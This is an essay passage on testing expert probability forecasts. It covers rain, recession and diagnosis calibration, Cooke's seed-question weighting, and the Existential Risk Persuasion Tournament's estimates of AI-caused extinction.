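In this thought experiment G's exaggeration is mild, because G says 1% where the truth averages 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about forecasters who exaggerate by orders of magnitude, and such forecasters are easier to catch. Suppose G says 1% about events that really have a probability of 1 in a million, and F gives the correct figure. F will almost certainly be ahead after a single question. That lead proves nothing yet, since F would be ahead 99 times out of 100 even if G were right. But if G were right, the chance of 300 questions without a single event would be only

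$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

A few hundred comparable questions are therefore enough to cast serious doubt on G. They would also expose the opposite error, where F keeps saying 1 in a million but the true probability is 1%. There would then be a 95% chance of at least one event in 300 questions, and even one would be extremely hard to reconcile with F's forecasts.

The questions have to be independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 banks a 1% chance of failing within the year. If the banks fall into ten groups that survive or fail together, there are only ten separate outcomes to check, and the chance that no bank fails is about 90% even if every forecast is right. Long lists of questions about rare events often have this weakness, because a single cause, such as a financial crisis, can produce many of the events.

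Testing forecasts of smaller probabilities also takes more questions. To reject a forecast of $q$ as too high, a tester needs about $3/q$ independent cases without an event. That is 3,000 cases for a forecast of 0.1% and 3 million for a forecast of 1 in a million.

So systematic overestimation can be detected for probabilities around 1%, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim, but they are right that it can't be detected for much smaller probabilities or from any single forecast. If one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, and we start out thinking each is equally likely to be right, humanity's survival until then would raise our confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 50.25%.

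## Weather, economics and medicine: how far the comparison holds

Defenders of judgement-based estimates argue that weather forecasters, economists and doctors also combine data with judgement, make mistakes and disagree with one another, but hardly anyone considers these fields unscientific. On this view, anyone who rejects an estimate of the risk of a reactor accident or an AI catastrophe because it contains judgement would have to reject weather forecasts for the same reason.

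These professions make a good test of the reply because researchers have checked their estimates and found large differences in accuracy. Weather forecasters' probabilities of rain were accurate. Economists rarely predict a recession a year ahead and are overconfident in their long-range forecasts. Doctors in one large survey overestimated the probability of common diseases, often by a factor of ten or more.

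### Rain probabilities

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965. In the decades when researchers first studied these forecasts, forecasters looked at observations and the output of statistical techniques, then chose each probability themselves. The official forecast was therefore a subjective probability, and forecasters knew within a day or so whether it had rained.

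The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler tested how good such numbers were. Their *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) describes three experiments in four of the service's offices. Their *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) draws on both experiments and everyday forecasts. They concluded that forecasters could give reliable (calibrated) probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes a book's summary of one such study, in which it rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain for the next day.

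The temperature results are more surprising, because people are usually bad at giving ranges. A 1981 review of calibration research, summarised in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), found that people's ranges missed the true value 20% to 50% of the time when they should have missed it 2% of the time. Some data suggested that weather forecasters were an exception. The reviewers could not tell whether this was because of training, experience or special instructions, or because tomorrow's high temperature is just easier to judge. Good calibration still seems unusual, and the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) describes overconfidence as much more common.

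Wright and colleagues cite a 1985 comparison in which weather forecasters were more accurate than the available statistical techniques for certain categories of weather. The forecasters had seen the statistical output first, so the comparison shows that their judgement could improve on that output, but not how well they would have done without it.

A badly calibrated rain forecaster can find out quickly. Suppose she issues two probabilities a day, and one in ten of them is 30%. She then makes 73 forecasts of 30% in a year. If 30% is right, it should rain after about 22 of them, and luck would almost never produce as many as 36, which is about how many to expect if the true frequency is 50%.

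### Growth forecasts and missed recessions

An economist who forecasts growth also has data and models, but the data may arrive late or be of poor quality, and the outcome is a year or two away. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. A recession here means a year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. The table compares these outcomes with the average forecast of private economists. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

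| | April of the year before | October of the year itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions forecast, out of 153 | 5 | 118 |
| False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | 8 | 33 |
| Share of forecast recessions that happened | 38% | 78% |
| Share of forecast growth years that became recessions | 11% | 3% |

The International Monetary Fund's economists did no better, missing 147 of the 153 recessions in their forecasts from April of the year before. Brigden, an economist quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2019), found that since 1988 the fund had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

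These were forecasts of growth, not probabilities of recession, so missing 148 of 153 recessions does not prove bad calibration. About 12% of the years were recessions, so an economist who gave every year a 12% chance of recession would be calibrated overall, even though her best guess would always be growth. If the errors of a 3% growth forecast follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the forecast implies about a 12% chance that output falls.

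But the economists also had trouble telling recession years from other years in advance. Until about the middle of the year before, their average forecasts for the two were almost the same, much as Anna gave a 30% chance of rain every day. After that the forecasts moved in the right direction, but too slowly. An and colleagues found that economists missed booms in a similar way, which suggests a general reluctance or inability to forecast large departures from normal growth. They think lack of information is the more likely explanation, but do not rule out incentives, since an economist may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they would gain by correctly predicting one.

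Researchers need stated probabilities to test calibration. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects them every quarter in its Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists divide 100% among several ranges, such as growth of 1% to 2%. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* covers 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the forecasters were on average 53% confident of being right and were right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two times in three.

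The size of the error depends on how far ahead the economists are looking. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed studied forecasts from 1982 to 2022 for Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). He took each forecaster's squared error $e^2$ and divided it by the variance $\sigma^2$ that the forecaster's own probabilities implied. If forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, the average of

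$$\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}$$

should be 1. For forecasts one to two years ahead it was between 2 and 4, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead it was below 1, which means that they were slightly better than they thought. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation the data are compatible with a ratio of 1 at every distance. The long-range results also depend on how one turns probabilities for a few ranges into a full distribution.

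The forecasters also differed widely in how uncertain they were. Some had a standard deviation below 1 percentage point for next year's growth through most of the period, while others were often above 2. These differences have a large effect on the estimated probability of rare outcomes. If two economists both forecast 3% growth and use a normal distribution, the one with a standard deviation of 1 point would put the chance of falling output at about 1 in 740, while the one with a standard deviation of 2 points would put it at about 1 in 15, which is about 50 times higher.

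### Clinicians' estimates of disease

A doctor can learn from medical research how common a disease is among similar patients and how much a test result should change the probability that a patient has it. The doctor then adds a judgement about the particular patient. In Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009), a reprint of a 1981 study, physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. Their estimates were too high, but they recognised which symptoms were more informative and appeared to take account of how common pneumonia was. They were rather like Ben, whose estimates of the chance of rain were always too high but who could tell wet days from dry ones.

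Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. Each read descriptions of four patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives the median answer and the range that Morgan and colleagues derived from published research.

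| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every median is above the range. To see where the errors came from, Morgan and colleagues used the likelihood ratio $LR$, the number by which a test result should multiply the odds of disease:

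$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=LR\times\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

A positive urine culture multiplies the odds of a urinary tract infection by 9, and the median practitioner's answers implied the same figure. But the practitioners misjudged how likely the patient was to have an infection before the test. After a positive result, someone who starts at 1% should end at about 8%, while someone who starts at 20% should end at about 69%.

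Practitioners also misjudged the mammogram itself. The median practitioner thought that a woman had a 5% chance of breast cancer before the test and still 5% after a negative result. According to the research, a negative result should cut the odds to between a quarter and a twentieth of their previous value. Practitioners did no better on an abstract question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce 1 true positive and about 50 false ones, so a person with a positive result has a 2% chance of being ill, but the median answer was 95%.

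The survey has limits. More than half of the respondents were still in residency, the supervised training that follows medical school. All of them judged hypothetical written cases, so nobody could check the answers against real outcomes. Morgan and colleagues compared the answers with ranges from the literature, which a panel of physicians settled by consensus, so the ranges also depend partly on judgement. No reasonable change in the ranges would remove the errors for three of the four diseases. The pneumonia case is less clear because the patient had a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side.

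In AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, a critic named Larson objects that the survey in effect asked whether a database retrieves information better than a person. He argues that the important question is whether wrong probabilities lead to wrong treatment, which he says the survey did not ask. However, it did ask practitioners whether they would treat, and about 73% would have given antibiotics for pneumonia after a negative chest X-ray. This could still be sensible if missing a case is much worse than treating a healthy person, so Larson is right that an inaccurate probability estimate need not mean poor care.

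Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports research on 2,810 European patients with an acute cough, whose doctors said before an X-ray whether they thought each patient had pneumonia. The doctors identified only 29% of the 140 patients who had it and wrongly diagnosed it in 31 others, for a total of about 72 diagnoses. But a yes-or-no diagnosis does not show how likely the doctor thought pneumonia was. A doctor who puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 30% may well say no, even if 30% is far too high.

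Forecasters may shift their probabilities to avoid the errors they consider worse. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) examined physicians' predictions of how long patients would survive. It found that the physicians' beliefs were badly calibrated and that they treated errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other. A scoring rule that rewards honesty would remove the incentive to shift a forecast, but nobody scores doctors' ordinary predictions.

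### Which judgements people can learn to make

Wright and colleagues argue that experts give good probabilities when a task is "learnable", meaning that there are relevant data or models and that experts regularly find out whether they were right. The task must also resemble the experts' usual work, and the answers must be in a form they know. In an earlier review, two of them had found that experts performed well in six studies and poorly in nine, and these conditions seemed to explain the difference.

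Repetition alone is not enough to make people good at judging probabilities. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters as groups that get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but according to Wright and colleagues they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did. The researchers who tested them thought the dealers had no reason to pay attention. Unlike bridge players, who lose if they misjudge the cards, dealers follow the rules whatever they believe.

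Feedback can also mislead when people act on their predictions in ways that affect the outcome. Weather forecasters do not have this problem because they cannot change the weather. Wright and colleagues borrow an example about a busy waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly. When they do, he concludes that he was right. A doctor who gives antibiotics to nearly everyone with a cough has the same problem. Most of the patients get better, including those who never had pneumonia, so she cannot judge from their recovery how many of her diagnoses were correct.

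This may explain why years of practice made so little difference in Morgan and colleagues' survey. Residents had a median of 1.5 years in practice and the other respondents 11, but fully qualified doctors put the probability of pneumonia slightly higher than residents did, and further from the published range. The fully qualified doctors did somewhat better on breast cancer, with a median estimate of 2% against the residents' 5%, though both were far too high.

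Economists do learn the outcome, but for recessions they learn it too rarely. At one recession every eight or nine years, someone who forecasts a single country's growth for 30 years will see three or four. Looking at more countries adds fewer independent cases than it adds recessions, because one crisis can cause recessions in many of them in the same year. The economy also changes while economists are learning about it. Growth in the United States became steadier in the 1980s, but the average uncertainty in the Survey of Professional Forecasters kept declining gradually until the early 1990s. A forecaster who relies on old cases has to judge whether they still apply, much as the volcanologists at Yucca Mountain did.

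Feedback has not removed the economists' overconfidence either. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) split each forecaster's revisions into the part that came from public information and the rest. They attribute the biases in the forecasts to forecasters' excessive confidence in their private information.

Other professional risk assessors may be worse off than economists. Life insurance underwriters judge how likely applicants are to die, but an error may take 20 years to appear. In one company, trainers assessed junior underwriters by how closely they agreed with their seniors, which can produce agreement without accuracy. When Wright and other colleagues asked underwriters and students to estimate the frequency of various causes of death, both groups guessed too high, and the underwriters did no better than the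 students. They did better only on some comparisons between pairs of causes. Wright and colleagues note that there may be no feedback at all for major accidents in the nuclear industry.

They suspect that experts on such hazards are no more accurate than the public, though the evidence either way is thin. The common belief that experts are better rests largely on a single study, in which 15 experts rated 30 hazards. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with yearly deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for three groups of laypeople, but the experts had taken "risk" to mean yearly deaths and the laypeople had not. Few studies have checked either group's estimates against real frequencies.

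### Record storms, new crises and new diseases

The reply compares ordinary rain, economic growth and pneumonia with events that have never happened. A fairer comparison would use cases in weather, economics and medicine that have no close precedent.

In weather forecasting, machine learning has made such a comparison possible. Traditional weather models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from physical equations. Newer models learn patterns from decades of past weather, and the best of them are now more accurate on average. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, studied how such a model handles a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. They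 then tested both versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, though the two versions were about equally good on global weather as a whole. Judging them by their everyday accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin at a time. The model then had some success with Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So a case can lack a local precedent and still be predictable if there are good parallels in another place.

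A second study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) by Zhang and colleagues, found that a leading physical model made smaller errors than several machine-learning models on actual record heat, cold and wind. The machine-learning models tended to forecast milder conditions than occurred, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by more. The physical equations hold on record days as well as ordinary ones, so a model based on them depends less on past extremes. The asteroid estimate was more trustworthy than the terrorism estimate for the same reason.

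Economists have no equations as reliable as those used in weather forecasting. In January 2008, the average forecast for American growth in 2009 was about 3%, but the outcome was about −3%. A forecaster who used a normal distribution centred on 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, would have given a result that bad a chance of about 1 in a billion. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance would have been about 1 in 700. The financial crisis was one of the "Big Surprises" that Thompson and Smith warn models can leave out.

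However, novelty can't fully explain why economists missed recessions. An and colleagues repeated their comparison without recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, and the forecasts looked much the same, so economists also failed to predict the familiar kind of recession that far ahead.

Forecasters can sometimes recognise that they are in a new situation. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the average uncertainty about growth reported in the Survey of Professional Forecasters doubled. But reported uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though most forecasters sharply raised their central forecasts for inflation. Their errors for both growth and inflation became much larger than before.

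Doctors facing a new disease lack the base rate that their calculations start from. In the early 1990s, British experts had to judge whether people could catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease", by eating infected beef. The closest precedent was scrapie, a related sheep disease that people do not appear to catch, and it proved a poor guide. Wright and colleagues cite the case as an example of suspect expert judgement about a rare hazard, since the experts predicted the later deaths badly. They add that politicians picked out reassuring predictions to calm the public, so the failure was partly due to how the government used the experts' judgements.

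### What the reply establishes

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that judgement makes a probability unscientific. Murphy and Winkler's forecasters used judgement to choose their probabilities, which passed the kind of test that critics ask for. The reply also weakens the argument from disagreement, because Morgan and colleagues found real doctors who disagreed much like the Cosmos Institute's imaginary cardiologists. When fully qualified doctors estimated the chance of reduced blood flow to the heart in the same patient with a positive stress test, the middle half of estimates ranged from 25% to 80%, while the published research put it at 2% to 11%. A critic who treats a wide spread as proof that a subject is unscientific would have to call primary care unscientific too.

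The objection applies only to probabilities that no one can compare with outcomes. Rain forecasts can be checked easily, and growth forecasts can be checked after a year or two. A diagnosis can be checked if someone follows up with the patients. The estimated probability of a dike cutting through Yucca Mountain cannot be checked this way, and neither can an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. To show that these estimates are comparable to rain forecasts, a defender would need to identify a similarity that bears on accuracy. The use of judgement is not enough, because good and bad forecasters both rely on it.

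The comparison also gives little reason to expect such estimates to be accurate. Economists and doctors have training and plenty of data, yet they still make large errors where they get little useful feedback. People who estimate unprecedented risks get even less. Good theory can partly make up for missing feedback, as it does for record weather and may do for dikes.

Errors in the three professions are also easier to correct. If a hospital knows that events its doctors rate as 80% likely happen only 35% of the time, it can adjust their estimates or tell them the actual frequency before they decide. A bank can widen an economist's range for growth two years ahead. Someone who suspects that the Yucca Mountain panel was overconfident can also widen its range, but there is no record of dikes cutting through repositories to show how much to widen it, or whether to raise or lower the central estimate.

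## Whether skill on answerable questions carries over to unanswerable ones

Nobody can score a geologist's estimate of the chance that a volcanic dike will cut through a repository, but researchers could score her answers to other questions about volcanoes and use the result to decide how far to trust that estimate. Researchers have tried this in two ways. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer seed questions from their own field alongside the questions that matter, and the organisers weight their judgements by how well they did on the seed questions. In forecasting tournaments, people predict events of the next few years as well as risks that run to 2100, and researchers might use the early scores to decide whose long-range estimates to trust more. Both methods work only if skill carries over from answerable questions to unanswerable ones.

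### How the classical model turns answers into weights

The questions that the organisers need answered, and cannot look up, are called target questions. Experts answer them in the same form as the seed questions. As Cooke and Goossens (2008) explain in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, an expert gives three values for each unknown quantity: a 5% value, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a 50% value and a 95% value. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers to a long list of seed questions should fall into the intervals in the proportions

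$$p=(0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$$

The organisers then look at where the true answers to the $N$ seed questions fell. If $s_i$ is the share that fell in interval $i$, they calculate

$$r=2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

which is zero if the shares match $p$ exactly and grows as they move away from it. For an expert with accurate probabilities and independent questions, $r$ roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as the observed $r$.

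Suppose there are ten seed questions, and David's true answers fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 times in the four intervals. Then

$$r=20\left[2\times 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05}+2\times 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.45}\right]\approx 6.2$$

and his score is about 0.10. Erik's fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so his $r$ is about 15.0 and his score about 0.002. He missed six times where David missed four, and his score is less than a fiftieth of David's.

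Counting only the misses, as in the earlier example of ten ranges, would lower David's score to about 0.01. Cooke's test gives him a higher score because it also checks for faults he does not have, such as 50% values that are nearly always too low.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model has a second score for informativeness. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it a little at both ends. They then compare the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that range. (For quantities that vary over orders of magnitude they use a logarithmic scale.) If $g_i$ is the share of the range that lies in the expert's interval $i$, the score for that question is

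$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{g_i}$$

and the organisers average it over the questions. The true answer hardly affects this score, so anyone can raise it by giving narrow ranges.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the informativeness score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The table includes David, Erik and Clara, who gives much wider ranges than the other two. All three give the same 50% value for each question. To keep the arithmetic simple, each question is rescaled so that the range runs from 0 to 100 and the 50% value is 50.

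| Expert | 5% and 95% values | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20 and 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 61% |
| David | 40 and 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 38% |
| Erik | 45 and 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 1% |

Erik's ranges are half as wide as David's, which raises his informativeness by only about half, while his two extra misses reduce his calibration score to nearly zero. Cooke intended calibration to matter more. He explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) that calibration dominates the product of the two scores and that informativeness mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

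For each target question, the organisers average the experts' distributions using these weights. The cut-off is needed because without it the weights would not be a proper scoring rule, even in the long run. The organisers set it at the value that gives the combined distribution the highest product of the two scores on the seed questions. Experts with good scores often end up with no weight. Cooke says this does not amount to rejecting them, since the remaining experts already cover their views.

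### What the cross-validation studies found

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) analyses 49 studies carried out since 2006, involving 516 experts and subjects from volcanoes and melting ice sheets to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05, but most panels had one or two members who did. The best and worst scores in a panel generally differed by a factor of 10,000 or more.

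Organisers can seldom check the target questions soon after a study, so Cooke and his colleagues tested the weights by cross-validation. They calculated the weights from about 80% of a panel's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, and they averaged the results over all 45. They scored a forecast that gave every expert equal weight in the same way.

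The product of calibration and informativeness was higher with performance weights than with equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If neither method were better, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in 42 or more studies would be about 2 in 10 million. With performance weights, the product was 1.63 times as high on average (geometric mean), and about twice as high in studies where a single expert received all the weight.

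The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out seeds, the mean calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Someone with perfectly accurate probabilities would average roughly 0.5, so both methods did well, but equal weights did slightly better. Performance weights win because the comparison uses the same product that the weights are built from. Cooke also invented the method. Many users of risk estimates worry mainly that the true value will fall outside the stated range, and they have less reason to prefer performance weights.

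Better central estimates would be a more independent benefit, since neither score directly rewards an expert for a 50% value close to the truth. Cooke and colleagues report that a plain average of the experts' 50% values had errors about 1.58 times as large as the performance-weighted forecast. But part of that improvement doesn't depend on the weights, because averaging the experts' whole distributions equally and then taking the 50% value already reduced the error by a factor of 1.29. That leaves a factor of about 1.22 for the weights, and the comparison appears to use the same seed questions that determined them, which would inflate this figure.

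The weights of individual experts can also depend heavily on which seed questions the organisers choose. In 2018, a panel of 20 ice-sheet experts answered 16 seed questions. When Cooke and his colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 of these questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received no weight with some sets and all of it with others. The studies support the method on average but, as Cooke and his colleagues acknowledge, do not validate any particular set of weights.

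The differences between experts were not just luck, however. Cooke and his colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers to each seed question among its members, 1,000 times per panel. If the good experts had only been lucky, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Bad answers tend to come from the same people, and shuffling spreads them across the whole panel, which lowers the good experts' scores.

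So an expert who does well on some seed questions tends to do well on others from the same study. None of these tests checks the further inference that the expert will also do well on the target questions.

### What seed questions measure

The size of that step depends on how closely the seeds resemble the targets. Cooke and Goossens cite studies in which performance on "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, did not predict performance on questions from the expert's own field, so they take seeds from the field. They leave the organisers to judge whether performance on the seeds is relevant to the targets. If no relevant seeds exist, they say, the organisers should stop aiming for a scientific consensus and choose a more modest goal, such as surveying what experts in the field believe.

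Seed questions can be found for subjects close to that of the Yucca Mountain estimate. One of the 49 studies concerned tectonic hazards to sites for radioactive waste in Japan, and its 21 experts answered 16 seed questions. The Yucca Mountain panel, which did not meet Cooke's requirement of empirical control, could therefore have met it for at least part of its subject.

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that such tests reveal who knows most. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), by the safety engineering researchers Rae and Alexander, summarises their dispute with Cooke. Bolger and Rowe argue that success on seed questions depends largely on skill in stating probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject may beat an overconfident expert whose estimates are closer to the truth. They see no reason to think that this advantage carries over to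 the target questions. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, not how close estimates are to the truth, and that there is no reason to think calibration fails to carry over.

Clara, David and Erik fit Bolger and Rowe's description. Their best guesses are identical, so by that measure they know the same amount, yet Clara gets 61% of the weight and Erik gets 1%. But Cooke's reply is a good one here, because a user who took Erik's ranges at face value would misjudge the risk of extreme values, however good his best guesses are. Calibration alone earns no weight, because someone who knew nothing and gave the values 5, 50 and 95 on each of these questions would have an informativeness score of zero.

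A stronger form of Bolger and Rowe's complaint is that the method wastes Erik's knowledge. If his ranges are consistently too narrow, the organisers could widen them instead of ignoring him, just as a listener could correct Ben's forecasts of rain. But they would need enough seed questions to work out how much to widen the ranges, and ten may be too few.

Each side of the debate over whether calibration carries over says the other must prove its case. The results from almanac questions weaken both positions. If seed questions measured only a general skill in stating probabilities, almanac questions should work just as well, and they do not. But if calibration on general knowledge does not carry over to an expert's own field, calibration on one part of the field may also not carry over to a more remote part. At Yucca Mountain, for example, good answers about eruptions would have shown little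 about how well the experts could judge the path of a dike.

Seed questions test the values that experts expect to be exceeded 5%, 50% or 95% of the time. Whichever side is right, an expert could therefore score excellently on them and still have no idea whether a tail risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

### Where expertise can be expected

Rae and Alexander consider what could make an expert better at estimating the risk of a major accident. The expert might have information that others lack, understand the causes, or be good at extrapolating from the past. Rae and Alexander discount the first of these because there are too few past accidents for anyone to have learned much from them, and an expert who thinks otherwise may only become overconfident.

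Skill that comes from understanding causes is more likely to carry over. An engineer can calculate the load at which a beam will break, even for a bridge that nobody has built before. Rae and Alexander expect experts to have the largest advantage where a few physical laws from one field determine the outcome, and the smallest where it is unclear what belongs in the model. They contrast predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature with predicting how governments will respond to climate change. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well-understood local causal mechanisms.

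They are right to say "plausibly", because the evidence they review is mostly indirect. They cite the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who holds that a little knowledge of a subject helps a forecaster but that more adds nothing. Their conclusion also does not contradict Cooke's results. Three quarters of his experts failed the calibration test, even though related measurements existed for the questions they answered.

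In the earlier examples, this conclusion gives experts a stronger claim to special standing on some parts of an estimate than on others. The Yucca Mountain geologists had a good claim on how a dike moves through rock and a weaker one on how many volcanoes lay undiscovered. In the ammonia plant, the claim is likewise stronger for how fast spilled ammonia evaporates than for how often somebody connects a flange badly. Standards for some safety-critical systems require failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate by testing. Rae and Alexander suggest that an expert who says such a system meets its target is really endorsing its design and the process behind it.

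Superforecasters are supposed to be skilled at extrapolation. They showed this skill between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, whose questions were mostly about political news. Researchers have credited their success to intelligence, practice with probabilities, motivation and discussion in teams. Rae and Alexander add that the superforecasters may just have known more about current affairs, in which case their skill would not extend to engineering or AI.

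### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed tournaments that would hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy and help move long-term debates forward. The largest attempt to connect a short-run record with long-run risks began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in these risks.

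The participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups, and after that in mixed teams, with a chance to revise their forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also paid for written arguments that persuaded others.

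For later years they could not wait for outcomes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
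| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The question, answered by 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The experts also disagreed widely with each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor's range of 0.25% to 12% comes from the experts' estimates for 2100. Humanity's survival to 2030 will be little evidence for either group's estimates over the other's.

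Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. They also found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassing feedback. The forecasts would also make sense if the worried participants disagreed with the rest about things that near-term questions do not cover, such as whether people could keep control of an AI much more capable than themselves.

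The format may have contributed too. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants describe waiting more than a week for feedback and working in teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. So the median for the experts who volunteered may not represent the field.

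According to the announcement, people who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of this could be sound reasoning, since AI might help someone build a biological weapon. But if their high estimates came mainly from knowledge of AI, it would be odd for them to be more worried about nuclear weapons too. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous or safe probably explains part of the disagreement.

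Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Nobody has shown that skill at predicting other people's opinions is a sign of accuracy about distant events, so this is not yet a reason to trust the lower figure. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

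It is also unclear how much the estimates depend on the form of the question. In the same project, the median estimate from members of the public fell by a factor of 750,000 when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be a factor of 750, far more than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

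### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, with experts judged on questions in their own field. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

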